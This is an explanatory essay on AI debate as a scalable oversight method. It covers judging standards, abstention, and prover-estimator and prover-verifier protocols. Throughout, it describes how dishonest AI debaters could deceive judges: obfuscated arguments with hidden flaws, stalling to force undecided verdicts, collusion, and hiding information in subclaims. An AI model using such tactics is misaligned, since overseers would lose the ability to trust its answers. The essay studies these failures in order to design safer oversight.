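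Irving and colleagues build up to PSPACE one statement at a time. A judge alone can settle the problems solvable in polynomial time. If Alice first makes a statement x, the judge can also settle the problems in NP, which have the form "is there an x that makes the judge accept?" If Bob then replies with y, the question becomes "is there an x such that the judge accepts whatever y Bob gives?" Each further statement adds another "there is" or "whatever". Complexity theorists already knew that every PSPACE problem has this form, with a polynomial number of statements and a polynomial-time check at the end. A debate of that length, judged by that check, therefore gives the right answer if both sides play perfectly.

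The judge sees only the y that Bob chose, not every y he might have given. That reply can stand in for all the others because Bob would have picked a winning reply if there had been one. Irving and colleagues compare this to having two AIs play a single game of Go to settle whether the first player can force a win. A person only has to check that the moves were legal and count the score. A single game can't prove how other games would have gone, but if the loser played perfectly, no better move was available.

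The prime-counting debate works the same way. Suppose Alice gives the correct count of 25 primes below 100, with 15 below 50 and 10 from 50 to 99. Bob attacks the 10, and they keep halving the range until they reach 97. By then the judge has checked a few additions and confirmed that 97 is prime, but nobody has checked the count of 15 below 50. The judge accepts 25 because Bob could have attacked any of Alice's counts and failed to show that one was wrong. If the range runs up to a 300-digit number, the debate takes about 1,000 halvings, so the judge does about 1,000 additions and one primality test.

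Even the earlier verdict against 26 requires some trust in the debaters, because the failed test at 91 shows only that Alice's breakdown contains an error. A careless debater could have the right total, 25, and still split it wrongly into 14 and 11.

Later work leaves the judge even less to check. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a circuit of s logic gates can compute the answer, the judge can decide the debate by reading log₂(s) + 3 bits of it, or about 23 bits for a million gates. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes a 2024 protocol in which Alice reports a probability for each step of a long computation. Bob can stop her at any step and call the report inaccurate. The verifier then tests only that step, and the result decides the debate. If Bob never stops her, Alice wins.

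### Eight numbers and a judge who can add two

Demski used a much smaller example to question this way of judging. The judge can add only two numbers at a time and wants the sum of a long list. Suppose the list is 3, 14, 8, 21, 5, 17, 11 and 12, and the judge has time for only three of the seven additions needed. Alice gives the correct sum, 91, and Bob says 92.

| Alice's claim | What it covers | Bob's response |
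|---|---|---|
| 91 = 46 + 45 | First four numbers, last four numbers | Challenges 45 |
| 45 = 22 + 23 | Fifth and sixth, seventh and eighth | Challenges 23 |
| 23 = 11 + 12 | The last two numbers on the list | Has nothing left to challenge |

The judge checks all three additions and finds them correct. But the judge has looked at only two of the eight numbers and is relying on Alice's word for the 46 and the 22. If the first four numbers added up to 47, Bob's answer would be right and everything the judge checked would look the same. A judge who demands proof therefore has to reject 91, although Alice has argued honestly and made no mistake. This judge also rejects 92, which Bob has not supported.

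A comparative judge accepts 91. If Bob believes the sum is 92, he must think one of Alice's figures is wrong, and he could have attacked the 46 but chose the 45. The same reasoning works just as well for longer lists: a debate about a million numbers takes about 20 rounds, while a full check takes 999,999 additions.

In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski draws the general conclusion that a judge who weighs each claim on its merits can accept only answers whose whole support the judge can check, which brings debate back to NP. NP still covers many useful problems. For example, a person who could never find the factors of a 300-digit number can check them by multiplying. To reach PSPACE, the judge must instead take claims about large computations as true until the other side disproves them, and must assume that at least one debater is honest. Demski thought this a strange thing to ask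 of a human judge.

Demski suggested fixing this by letting the judge open further debates about unsupported claims, such as the 46. If the judge demands full proof in those debates too, the debates will end up using all seven additions. The fix saves work only if the judge can trust the result of a smaller debate without checking it, for instance because an earlier version of the system has a good record on such questions. Demski pointed out that this would need its own safety argument.

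A debater can also have an incentive to withhold the details behind its answer. Demski imagines a first debater who states a total and refuses to break it down, because every extra figure gives the opponent something to attack. Refusing is a good strategy if the judge can't check the sum and thinks the first speaker is usually honest. A proof standard defeats this strategy, since an unsupported total can't win, but in this example an honest breakdown can't win either because the judge can't check it.

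### How much silence is worth

In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Beth Barnes, who worked on debate at OpenAI, said that a win is evidence for an answer only if the opponent played reasonably and raised all the relevant criticisms. Suppose the judge initially gives Alice's answer a 50% chance of being right. If the answer is wrong, her opponent, Bob, exposes the flaw with probability f, and if it is right, he never fools the judge. When Bob exposes nothing, the probability that Alice is right becomes 1/(2 − f), which is 67% if f is 0.5, 91% if f is 0.9 and 99% if f is 0.99. If Bob has agreed to stay silent, f is zero and the probability stays at 50%.

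Even skilled debaters leave many claims unanswered. Michael and colleagues, whose debaters were mostly members of a university debate team, examined the debates in which the judge chose the wrong answer. In 46% of them, the honest side had failed to present important evidence when it was needed, and in 21%, a debater had not responded to the other's arguments. These figures cover only debates that the judge got wrong, so they don't give a value for f. Judges seem to rely on unrefuted claims when they can. Human debaters quoted 362 characters of the story per round, while lone consultants quoted 402. The researchers suggest that a claim needs less evidence when the opponent cannot refute it.

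The crudest comparative rule accepts whatever nobody has refuted by the end, which rewards whoever speaks last. Paul Christiano replied to Demski with a rule that depends on how many rounds are left. If nobody challenges a statement while N rounds remain, the judge should treat it as one that could survive an N-round debate. With no rounds left, the lack of a challenge isn't evidence, so the judge can rely only on the statement's own plausibility. Alice's 46 would therefore get more credit if she gave it early than in her last turn. Christiano admitted that nobody knew exactly how much a judge should infer from a claim surviving N rounds.

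In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) let Bob win without knowing which of Alice's claims is false. The original PSPACE result requires him to identify the false claim, which they point out can be much harder than making the claims was. In their protocol, Alice supports her answer with several smaller claims, and she loses immediately if Bob can show that a small error among them would overturn her conclusion. Otherwise he picks one at random, the debate continues on that claim, and a human checks only the last claim.

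In their example, a statistical assumption counts as justified if most of 99 published papers support it. If Alice says that 66 papers do and the assumption is unjustified, she must be wrong about at least 17 of them. Checking one of the 66 at random would then find a false claim at least a quarter of the time. If she says that only 50 papers support it, a single error would reverse the majority. Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it, so the protocol treats her argument as too fragile.

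Surviving one such debate is very weak evidence that an answer is true. If an argument has three levels and Bob has a one-in-four chance of succeeding at each, a false answer may lose only one debate in 64. A 95% chance of catching it takes about 190 repetitions, still far fewer than the argument's 970,299 bottom-level claims. An honest Alice with a robust argument wins every time. But she loses if exactly 50 papers support a true assumption and she has no other way to argue for it.

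### The case for demanding proof

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes a research plan in which a debate goes undecided if neither side gives the judge a complete and convincing argument. The researchers meant this partly as protection against obfuscated arguments, the long, flawed arguments described in *Debate update* in which neither side can locate the flaw. Replying to a question under the update, one of the team said that they had left abstention out of their experiments mainly for simplicity. The reply also gives the main argument for including it. Ideally, a dishonest debater could then win only if three conditions all held:

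1. The honest debater fails to rebut the dishonest arguments.
2. The judge finds the dishonest arguments sufficient.
3. The judge finds the honest arguments insufficient.

The first condition depends on the honest debater's skill, and it also helps a comparative judge. The proof standard adds most to the second, because in a forced choice a dishonest case that doesn't convince the judge can still win if the honest case looks slightly worse. The third helps only when the honest side can make a complete case. In the eight-number debate, no complete case fits into three additions, so this condition always holds but doesn't help.

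An example with invented numbers shows what the proof standard might gain and lose. Suppose the honest side fails to rebut the dishonest case 30% of the time, and the judge finds 40% of those unrebutted cases sufficient, so the dishonest case is sufficient in 12% of debates. Suppose also that the honest case is sufficient in half of debates, whether or not the dishonest case is. If the judge decides only when exactly one case is sufficient, the honest side wins 44% of debates, the dishonest side wins 6%, and half end undecided. If the judge had to settle the undecided debates by tossing a coin, it would be right in 69% of all debates and wrong in 31%. Compared with that, the proof standard removes 25 of every 31 wrong verdicts and 25 of every 69 right ones.

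It is optimistic to assume that a failed rebuttal and an incomplete honest case are independent, because a difficult question can make both more likely. If the honest case were always incomplete when the rebuttal failed, the dishonest side would win 12% of debates instead of 6%.

According to the reply, the honest debater's job becomes significantly harder, but this is acceptable because debate already relies on the assumption that honesty has a built-in advantage. The stricter standard cannot create that advantage. For example, if each side's case independently had a 30% chance of being sufficient, each side would win 21% of debates and 58% would end undecided. When the judge did pick a winner, it would be right only half the time.

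*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that, on questions with no established right answer, models were more persuasive when they defended positions they already held. But in direct comparisons, their arguments against their own beliefs were rated higher for quality, especially for clarity and relevance. The paper also notes that a debater assigned the true answer may not believe it, and that one who believes the false answer could argue for it just as well. Any advantage from sincerity therefore favours the truth only when the models' beliefs are correct.

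In its reply, the Anthropic team also doubted that abstention was necessary. It mainly wanted debate for low-stakes uses, where average performance matters and one bad verdict does little harm. The difference between 31% wrong and 6% wrong would matter far more to an overseer who acts on every verdict.

Michael and colleagues suggest changing the standard over time. In the worst case, judges can begin by deciding only when one side has given positive proof, though this gives up some of the original proposal's power. As debaters improve and judges learn how skilled they are, judges can move towards treating a lack of refutation as proof. In the calculation above, they would do this once f is high enough. Developers could estimate f by planting flaws in test arguments and counting how many the opponent exposes. But a high score on planted flaws might not carry over to harder questions, where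 the overseer most needs the opponent to expose flaws.

A judge can also put the burden of proof on one side only, as in Kenton and colleagues' 2026 mathematics experiment. The instructions let Alice use standard undergraduate facts without proof. But if she relies on an advanced result without proving it in full, the judge must call her solution incorrect, so she can lose even when her answer is right. One reason for this rule is that she might have invented the result.

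### When neither side is honest

A comparative judge usually also assumes that one of the two sides is telling the truth. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues made this an explicit rule for the debates they ran between people at OpenAI in 2019, telling judges to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest. A debater lost if the judge found compelling evidence that they had lied, and the judge could accept anything both debaters agreed on. Looking for a lie is often much easier than weighing two complete arguments. In one of their examples, a dispute over whether there are eight or nine primes up to 20 narrows to the numbers from 6 to 10, where the judge can see that 7 is the only prime.

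Barnes and colleagues knew that the assumption could be false, but argued that this wouldn't affect the best strategy. If honesty beats every dishonest strategy more than half the time, perfect players will be honest, so it doesn't matter how the judge would treat two liars. They were less sure about training, which begins with imperfect players. A judge who rewards only complete honesty may give two dishonest debaters no reason to become less dishonest. A commenter replied that the more blatant liar will usually get caught first, which would still push training toward honesty. That may make the judge's decision good enough as a reward, but not as a verdict, because the judge still adopts the other liar's answer.

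Agreement between the debaters can mislead the judge even when one of them is honest. In the 2019 rules, a debater who challenges an objection stakes the whole debate on it. Suppose the honest side would defeat a false objection 80% of the time but has an 88% chance of winning if it concedes. It does better to concede, and the judge, following instructions, then treats the false objection as probably valid. Barnes and colleagues said they were fairly sure their instructions on this were wrong.

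The assumption combines two claims: that one of the answers is right, and that the debater defending it argues truthfully. Kenton and colleagues' mathematics game guarantees the first, since Alice's answer must be either correct or incorrect. But when debaters are assigned dates for a library move, every date could be wrong. Even in Michael and colleagues' experiment, which used carefully selected questions, debaters later rated about 3% of the officially correct answers on the incorrect side of the scale and another 10% as completely ambiguous. At least one debater with the correct answer also lied deliberately, thinking it would help. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) warns that advanced debaters might collude, and that they might argue better for some positions whether or not those are true.

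The effect on the judge depends on which refutations succeed. Suppose both answers are wrong 16% of the time, the lower estimate given earlier for two separate attempts at visual puzzles. Otherwise one answer is right, and it is equally likely to be Alice's or Bob's. Suppose also that the judge sees a convincing refutation of 60% of wrong answers and 5% of right answers, independently for each side.

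| What the judge sees | Alice is right | Bob is right | Both are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither answer refuted | 46% | 46% | 7% |
| Only Alice's answer refuted | 3% | 84% | 13% |
| Both answers refuted | 15% | 15% | 70% |

In the first two rows, letting the judge declare both answers wrong would change little. If only Alice's answer has been refuted, Bob's is still a good choice. When both have been refuted, whichever answer the judge picks is wrong 85% of the time. A judge who assumes that one side must be honest has to dismiss one of the refutations as a mistake, and is back to even odds between the two answers. A judge who can declare both answers wrong can accept both refutations.

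Failing to prove either answer is not the same as refuting both. In the first row, there is only a 7% chance that both answers are wrong, so the judge should abstain, though a judge who wants proof may reject both because neither side has made its case. The verdict in the third row also depends on how easily a debater can make a right answer look wrong. If that happened 40% of the time instead of 5%, there would be only a 22% chance that both answers were wrong after two successful refutations, and the judge should abstain there too.

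## Debates that nobody can settle

A judge who trusts an argument because the opponent has exposed no flaw in it assumes that a skilled opponent would expose one if it existed. Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that this assumption often failed when people at OpenAI debated tricky physics problems. The honest debater knew that the other side's conclusion was wrong, but the argument for it was so obfuscated that neither side could find the flaw. A judge who has to pick a winner gives debaters a reason to produce more such arguments.

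### How to hide a flaw from both sides

Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. The debaters are asked whether it has any prime factors. Suppose neither can find them. Both can still be sure they exist, because fast tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. The honest debater presents such a test, with a proof that it works. The dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and that it has none above X.

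At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't tell which. A debater who could always tell could repeatedly halve the search and find a factor after about a thousand answers. So the honest debater can only insist that there is a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater insists the same about the proof that the test works.

A dishonest debater can also defend any false conclusion F by choosing a statement A that both sides consider a toss-up, then claiming that A is true and that if A is true, so is F. Exactly one of these claims is false. If A is false, the first claim is false, and if A is true, the second is, because in logic an "if" claim is false only when its first part is true and its second part false. The debater can defend each claim in the same way with a fresh toss-up, which gives four claims, again with exactly one false. Ten rounds produce 1,024 claims,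 and a judge who checks 50 at random has about a 5% chance of finding the false one.

A real debater would choose toss-ups that sound relevant. Barnes and Christiano recommend a statement that an honest debater might plausibly make, and that is probably true if the debater's answer is right but about 50% likely if it is wrong. After many repetitions, the debater has either a true claim to defend or enough useful false ones to support nearly anything.

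The prime-counting debate can fail in a similar way. Barnes and colleagues consider debaters who can count exactly in small ranges but can only estimate in large ones. Suppose Alice overstates a total by 8 and spreads the excess evenly, so that each half is too high by 4 and each quarter by 2. Bob's estimates are too rough to reveal these errors, so he has to guess which half to attack. After 20 halvings there are about a million final ranges, and at most 8 of them contain a mistake. Bob reaches one of those in about one debate in 131,000.

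This can happen without anyone planning it. In one of the 2019 physics problems, Barnes argued both sides of a question about which of two pipes squirts water further. Barnes was confident that, without friction, they squirt equally far, because otherwise a perpetual motion machine would be possible. But an argument from Bernoulli's principle, which links faster flow to lower pressure, seemed to show that one pipe squirts further. Barnes was fairly sure that this argument was wrong but couldn't find the mistake. The perpetual motion argument gave the right answer, but it didn't help locate the mistake because it relied on different reasoning.

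### Why the judge can't simply distrust long arguments

The OpenAI rules have the judge compare the two sides, so an obfuscator could win outright. If the judge instead sees two long, unrefuted arguments and guesses, the obfuscator wins about half the time, which is still far more often than a debater with a false answer should win against a capable opponent.

Penalising any argument that the other side calls flawed would not help, because a dishonest debater can make the same complaint about an honest argument. The judge sees a complicated argument that one debater considers trustworthy, while the other says it contains an error but cannot say where. Every step of an honest argument is correct, but so is almost every step of an obfuscated one, so the judge is unlikely to tell them apart by checking a few steps.

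Barnes and Christiano looked for other differences between obfuscated and honest arguments. An obfuscated argument doesn't reflect how the debater reached the conclusion, but neither does an honest expert's argument if the expert relied on intuition and has to spell everything out for a layperson. Honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step. Two of the honest physics arguments already had around 30 claims each when the researchers had written out less than half of the structure. To side with the honest debater, the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a single claim, which they thought was probably too much to ask. Even that may not be enough, because if 60 steps each have an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 55%.

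The RSA case is easier than most. The honest debater might explain that mistakes in a short proof are easy to find and that factors of a huge number are not, so the lack of a known mistake supports only the proof. But a debater with a physics problem may have no such explanation. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can rely only on arguments that are small enough, or robust enough, for a random search to find the flaw. Limiting debaters to polynomial time reduces debate to roughly NP, except that the checker may use random tests.

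### Leaving the debate undecided

An overseer can deny an obfuscating debater the win by not deciding. Sam Bowman and Tamera Lanham's research agenda for Anthropic and New York University, quoted in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, calls this option "graceful failures". The judge in this agenda weighs the whole exchange rather than following one disputed claim down to a detail. Bowman and Lanham expected this to make debate less brittle, but they also expected that some questions would take enormous resources to resolve and that others might be impossible. Some debates would therefore end without a verdict even if nobody obfuscated.

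Suppose an overseer has 100 questions. On 60 of them, the honest side has an argument the judge can check in full. On the other 40, its only argument is too long to check, and the dishonest side offers an obfuscated one. A judge who must pick a side will guess on those 40 and get about 20 wrong. Leaving them undecided avoids those errors. Irving and colleagues had this benefit in mind when they wrote, "Honest ignorance is fine; successful lies could be disastrous."

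But the overseer most needed debate for the 40 undecided questions. For the other 60, a single AI could have written out the honest argument and the judge could have checked it. The undecided rule treats a true conclusion with a long, sound argument the same as a false conclusion with an obfuscated one. The dishonest side may not need its own argument, since it can get an undecided verdict by insisting that the honest argument has a flaw somewhere.

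The rule also rewards a losing debater for preventing a decision. Bowman's *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes training each debater on the judge's confidence in its answer. If the judge ends at 50/50, each side gets one half, so a losing debater gains by obfuscating. Barnes and colleagues had already raised the concern in 2019 that a dishonest debater might stall, sow confusion, or claim support from a computation too long for either side to follow. When the rules assign one correct and one incorrect answer, the debater with the incorrect answer always has an incentive to try these tactics.

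To discourage losing debaters from gambling, Irving and colleagues suggested having the judge give Alice a score between −1 and 1, and Bob the negative of that score, so that a debater no longer benefits from a gamble that lowers its average score. This doesn't deter obfuscation, because a debater heading for −0.8 who leaves the judge undecided, with a score of 0, improves both its average score and its chances of winning.

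Forcing the judge to pick a side wouldn't deter the obfuscator either, and the judge's random guesses would add wrong answers. But the overseer can't read an undecided debate as a sign that the question was hard, because one side may have obscured the debate only to avoid losing. Anthropic's 2023 experiments didn't let the judge leave a debate undecided, so they don't show how often trained debaters would do this.

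### Arguing that the question can't be settled

Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 that the judge should reward a debater for admitting ignorance only if the debater successfully argues that the ignorance is justified. In the holiday debate, Alice could argue that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare with confidence. Bob could defeat this argument by naming an advantage of Bali that nothing about Alaska offsets. If Alice only had to declare the question too hard, she could do so whenever she was losing, and the debate would be useless.

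A debater can prove such a claim in a debate about a long board game. Suppose the debate has room for 100 moves, and Alice says the game will take more than that to resolve. She and Bob play it, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to hold out. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has shown that the debate could settle the question. Otherwise, Alice has shown that the result depends on later moves.

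Irving and colleagues also work through two small game trees. Two players, Max and Min, take turns choosing a branch, and Max goes first. Each path ends in a number, which Max wants to be high and Min wants to be low. The value of the tree is the number they reach if both play perfectly. The debaters argue about whether this value is at most 4, but the debate allows only two moves and some paths take three.

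In the first tree, Min can answer either opening by Max with a move that ends the game at 4 or at 2. Min therefore proves within two moves that the value is at most 4. The tree also contains longer paths, but Max can't win by pointing them out, because Min never has to enter them.

The second tree has a value of 5. Max first moves to a position where Min has two options. One ends at 10, which would immediately refute the claim that Max can be held to 4. The other leads to a position where Max must choose again, but the debate has run out of moves. Max has not shown that the value is 5, or even above 4, but has shown that Min can't establish a value of 4 or less in two moves. A judge who had to answer yes or no would be guessing about Max's next move.

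The two trees show why a player can't claim ignorance just because unexamined possibilities exist. Irving and colleagues note that professional Go games very rarely last more than 400 moves, while mathematicians have constructed artificial ones that last over 10^47. A player who could claim ignorance by mentioning those games would never have to lose. Alice has to show that good play leads into the part of the tree that the debate can't reach.

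This remedy makes "the debate can't settle this" an answer that one side defends and the other attacks, so even a judge under a forced choice can adopt it. One side wins and the other loses, so a losing debater no longer collects half the reward just by leaving the judge confused. But Alice may be able to earn a full win by filling the debate with confusing claims and then arguing, perhaps correctly, that nobody can sort them out in the time left. Bob can counter this only by showing a short route to the answer that avoids her confusing claims, which he can't do if the question has no short honest argument.

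An honest debater facing an obfuscated argument has the opposite difficulty. One commenter on *Debate update* suggested that the honest side should start a debate about whether the argument is obfuscated. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but worried that the honest side's reasons might be hard to convey. An expert may recognise a bad approach because they have solved many physics problems and seen that some approaches turn messy. Max can simply play towards the long path in the game tree, but the expert has nothing comparable to show the judge.

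Irving and colleagues worried that if the judge accepts any remaining doubt as a justification for claiming ignorance, the best strategy in every debate may be to argue that nobody can know anything for certain. Developers would notice if debaters claimed ignorance so often that debate became useless, but they might miss the opposite failure, where Alice confidently answers a question she should have called unanswerable and Bob can't win by pointing that out.

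Developers could also ask for the judge's opinion after each statement, which Irving and colleagues suggest as a way to measure whether a debate has converged. If each new statement still reverses the judge's view near the end, the judge has a good reason to abstain, whatever the debaters argue. A settled opinion is less informative, since an obfuscated argument may have persuaded the judge.

### Making the obfuscator find the error

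A third approach changes the game so that an argument earns no reward if it has a flaw nobody can find. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) presents protocols in which the honest side can win with a feasible amount of computation even if the dishonest side uses exponentially more. However, debaters must write out a complete argument that a human could check. For a large change to a computer program, they would have to explain every piece of the code in advance.

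The protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* lets the debaters keep zooming in on one claim but reverses the burden of finding errors. Alice, the prover, makes an argument. Bob, the estimator, doesn't have to identify a false step and only has to say how likely each step is to be true. The debate then runs as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives his probability that the answer is yes.
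2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into smaller claims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false among the smaller claims.
4. The system draws one combination at random from Bob's probabilities and works out whether the original claim would then be true. If the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction Alice predicted, she earns the difference and Bob loses it. If it differs in the other direction, she pays him.
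5. Alice picks one of the smaller claims, and the players repeat the process for that claim.
6. At the last level, human judgement of the evidence replaces the random draw.

Alice also gets a small starting reward if a random draw from Bob's first probability agrees with her answer. Suppose she says that a number has no factors. Bob has run a quick test and knows that it has some, so he gives her claim a probability of 0%. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that no range contains a factor of the number. Bob knows that exactly one of these ten claims is false but doesn't know which, so he gives each a 90% chance of being true. Every draw from his probabilities contains one false claim, which makes Alice's original claim false, as he said, so she earns nothing from the comparison.

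Alice then picks a range, which we assume a person can check. If she says that Bob's 90% is too low, she earns 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so she averages zero. In the original debate game, Bob would have had to name the range containing the factor, and would have failed nine times out of ten. Here Alice has to find a mistake in Bob's probabilities, so Bob wins if neither of them can find one.

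The researchers prove that for any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob who does about this well using not much more computation than she needs. But Bob's workload grows very quickly with the number of smaller claims, by a factor of 512 for three claims and about a billion for ten. The proof also constructs Bob by a procedure that uses the true answers, so developers can't run it and have to hope that training finds a similar strategy.

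### What honest provers have to give up

Bob could also use low probabilities against an honest argument. Suppose all 100 steps of a proof are correct and the conclusion needs every one of them. Bob can say that exactly one step is wrong and give each a 99% chance of being right. Each probability is only one percentage point too low, but together they imply that the conclusion is certainly false. He would give the same probabilities against an obfuscated argument with one hidden flaw, where they would be accurate.

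The protocol therefore works only for honest arguments that are *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if shifting the probability of each smaller claim by at most some amount ε changes the chance of reaching the right conclusion by at most ρ times ε. In the paper's example, two thirds of all studies find that a drug works. The majority disappears only if a quarter of those studies turn out to be wrong, so Bob has to be off by 25 percentage points on each of them to overturn the conclusion, and ρ is 4. For the 100-step proof, ρ is 100. (An earlier version defined stability differently and contained an error in its main theorem, which the revision of July 2026 corrects.)

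Each round's rewards are ρ times those of the round before. Bob can lie for several rounds, but eventually he either switches to accurate probabilities, which contradict his earlier ones, or faces the human check. If Alice is honest, she then gains more than she has lost so far. With d levels of smaller claims, she earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average. The table shows the results for three levels, assuming the arguments at each level are alike.

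| Type of argument | ρ | Honest prover's guaranteed average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Two thirds of the studies agree | 4 | 1/256 |
| Ten steps, all needed | 10 | 1/10,000 |
| A hundred steps, all needed | 100 | 1/100,000,000 |

A prover who answers correctly only half the time can expect at most about half the reward of an honest one, plus a small error term. Training could detect this difference after roughly 64 debates for the study-based argument, but would need on the order of a million for the hundred-step argument. The researchers suggest requiring computer-checkable proofs for mathematical claims and using debate for conclusions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

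The theorem guarantees that Alice will answer almost all questions correctly if training reaches an equilibrium in which she settles on a strategy first and Bob responds to it as well as he can. But it also requires that she have a stable argument for almost every question and be able to answer every smaller claim in it. For a guarantee of 95% accuracy with ρ at 4 and three levels, each of these two conditions can fail on at most about one in 25,600 questions.

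### Is a win for the estimator a rejection?

The researchers say that the protocol "rejects the prover's argument" when an honest prover has only unstable arguments. For the overseer, this result is closest to an abstention, because rejecting an argument for one answer doesn't establish the other. If Alice says yes and loses because her argument is unstable, she might also have lost with an unstable argument for no.

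An undecided debate in the Anthropic-NYU agenda gives half the reward to a losing prover, but this result gives Bob the win, so Alice has no reason to create confusion that neither of them can resolve. She has a reason to look for a stable argument instead, and one is enough even if most arguments for her answer are unstable. If she has one, Bob can't use confusion to avoid losing, since she can catch him if he puts low probabilities on true claims.

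An overseer still shouldn't read the score of a single debate as a verdict, because scores depend on random draws and the guarantees hold only on average over many questions. The overseer can instead compare the average score of Alice, the trained prover, with the level that an honest prover with stable arguments would reach. If Alice falls short, the overseer has grounds for not relying on her answers in general, but learns little about which of them are wrong.

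### Trying it with language models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play this game on multiple-choice questions about long passages. They used Llama models with one, three and eight billion parameters, and used stronger models in place of the human at the last level. They updated the estimator after every round of training to bring its probabilities closer to the stronger models' labels. They updated the prover after every fifth round to increase its reward.

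Neither player learned much. In the main run, with the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% without a clear upward trend. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed from the original model's. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter run, the smaller claims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% even though it could read the passage. The largest model took four days for 120 rounds and did no better.

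Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what training can teach, and say that scale alone doesn't explain it. They have little evidence for that. They list small models, shallow debates and unreliable labels among the likely causes, and the prover changed too little to show how the incentives would have shaped it. They also trained the estimator on labels, whereas the original game rewards it for the prover's losses, and they didn't test obfuscated arguments. The run does show that a proof about equilibrium doesn't guarantee that ordinary training will get close to one.

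That gap matters for the 2025 safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues, which outlines how developers might argue that a debate-trained system is safe to use. As Guan and Hou describe it, the sketch proposes fine-tuning a language model through a debate process that meets the theory's requirements. A game in which obfuscation wins can't meet them, because dishonest answers would earn more than honest ones. The designers of prover-estimator debate offer their protocol as a contribution to the theory behind such a case, and say that many other parts of the sketch still need work. They leave open several problems, including systematic errors in human judgement and the possibility that debaters hide information in the smaller claims.

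## When only one answer is offered

Prover-estimator debate gives the overseer only Alice's answer, and no answer if she loses. Prover-verifier games, consultancy on an open question, and debates between a proposer and a critic work the same way. Judges in these protocols don't need a special option to reject, because "no" is already one of their two verdicts. Designers have to decide how often a judge should say no.

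Extra checks catch more false claims but also reject more true ones, as the conference schedule example showed. Sometimes no number of checks meets the targets for both. Suppose again that a bad schedule breaks one requirement in ten and that the organiser misreads one good entry in a hundred. Accepting fewer than 5% of bad schedules takes at least 29 checks, but accepting at least 90% of good ones allows at most 10. With ten checks, 35% of bad schedules get through. An organiser who misread only one entry in a thousand could make 29 checks and still accept 97% of good schedules. But Zhang and colleagues point out that more checks spread a reviewer's limited effort more thinly, which can make each check less reliable.

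### What a rejection costs the prover

In the game that Anil and colleagues introduced, the verifier reports a probability that the answer is yes. The verifier's loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer. The prover's loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the verifier gave to yes, whether or not yes is correct. Suppose the verifier reports 90% and the logarithms are base 2. If yes is correct, each player loses 0.15. If no is correct, the prover still loses 0.15, but the verifier loses 3.3. The prover never gains from a rejection, so the players share an interest when yes is correct and have opposite interests when no is correct.

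Kirchner and colleagues know the answers to their mathematics problems, so their rewards can depend on the truth as well as on the verifier's verdict. The verifier's loss is its average error in classifying solutions, half of them from the helpful prover and half from the sneaky one. In the theory, a prover earns more for any solution that fits its role (correct for the helpful prover, incorrect for the sneaky one) than for any that doesn't. Among solutions that fit, those the verifier scores higher earn more. The helpful prover therefore earns more for a correct solution that the verifier rejects than for an incorrect one that it accepts.

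In practice, training went better under a different rule than under one closer to the theory. A solution that scored below the average of the prover's attempts at the same problem earned −1, whether or not it fitted the prover's role. A solution that scored above the average earned its margin over the average if it fitted the role, and lost that margin if it didn't. A helpful prover thus lost 1 for a correct solution that scored just below average, but only 0.1 for a wrong one that scored 0.1 above it. This discouraged correct solutions that the verifier couldn't follow. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that under the rule closer to the theory, the helpful and sneaky provers drifted into different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics.

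### Why the verifier has to commit first

The outcome also depends on who chooses a strategy first. Anil and colleagues show this with a tiny game in which the correct answer is yes half the time and only the prover sees the answer. The prover can send evidence that it cannot fake, or send the same blank message every time. Each cell shows how often the verifier is right, then how often the prover gets a yes.

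| Verifier's rule | Prover sends evidence | Prover sends blanks |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only on evidence for yes | 100%, 50% | 50%, 0% |
| Reject everything | 50%, 0% | 50%, 0% |
| Accept everything | 50%, 100% | 50%, 100% |

If the prover and verifier choose at the same moment, they can get stuck with the prover sending only blanks and the verifier rejecting everything. Blanks leave the verifier right half the time whatever it does, and the prover gets no acceptances whatever it sends. Neither gains by changing alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. It is a weak one because the verifier could start accepting on evidence without becoming less accurate, and the prover would then do better by sending evidence.

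With logarithmic losses, the trap is slightly different. Rejecting a true claim with complete certainty brings an infinite loss, so the stuck verifier answers 50% to everything instead. If the verifier raises its probability of yes even slightly when it sees evidence, the prover gains by sending evidence. Anil and colleagues prove that ordinary training escapes the trap in a game like this one if the prover starts with some chance of sending every message and the verifier learns fast enough.

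A verifier that commits first avoids the trap. Since the prover will then choose its best response, the verifier does best to accept only when shown evidence. This rule leads the prover to send evidence, and the verifier is right every time. If the prover commits first, it sends blanks. Evidence would let the verifier identify every no with certainty, giving the prover an infinite loss, whereas blanks keep the verifier at 50% and the prover's loss at only 1.

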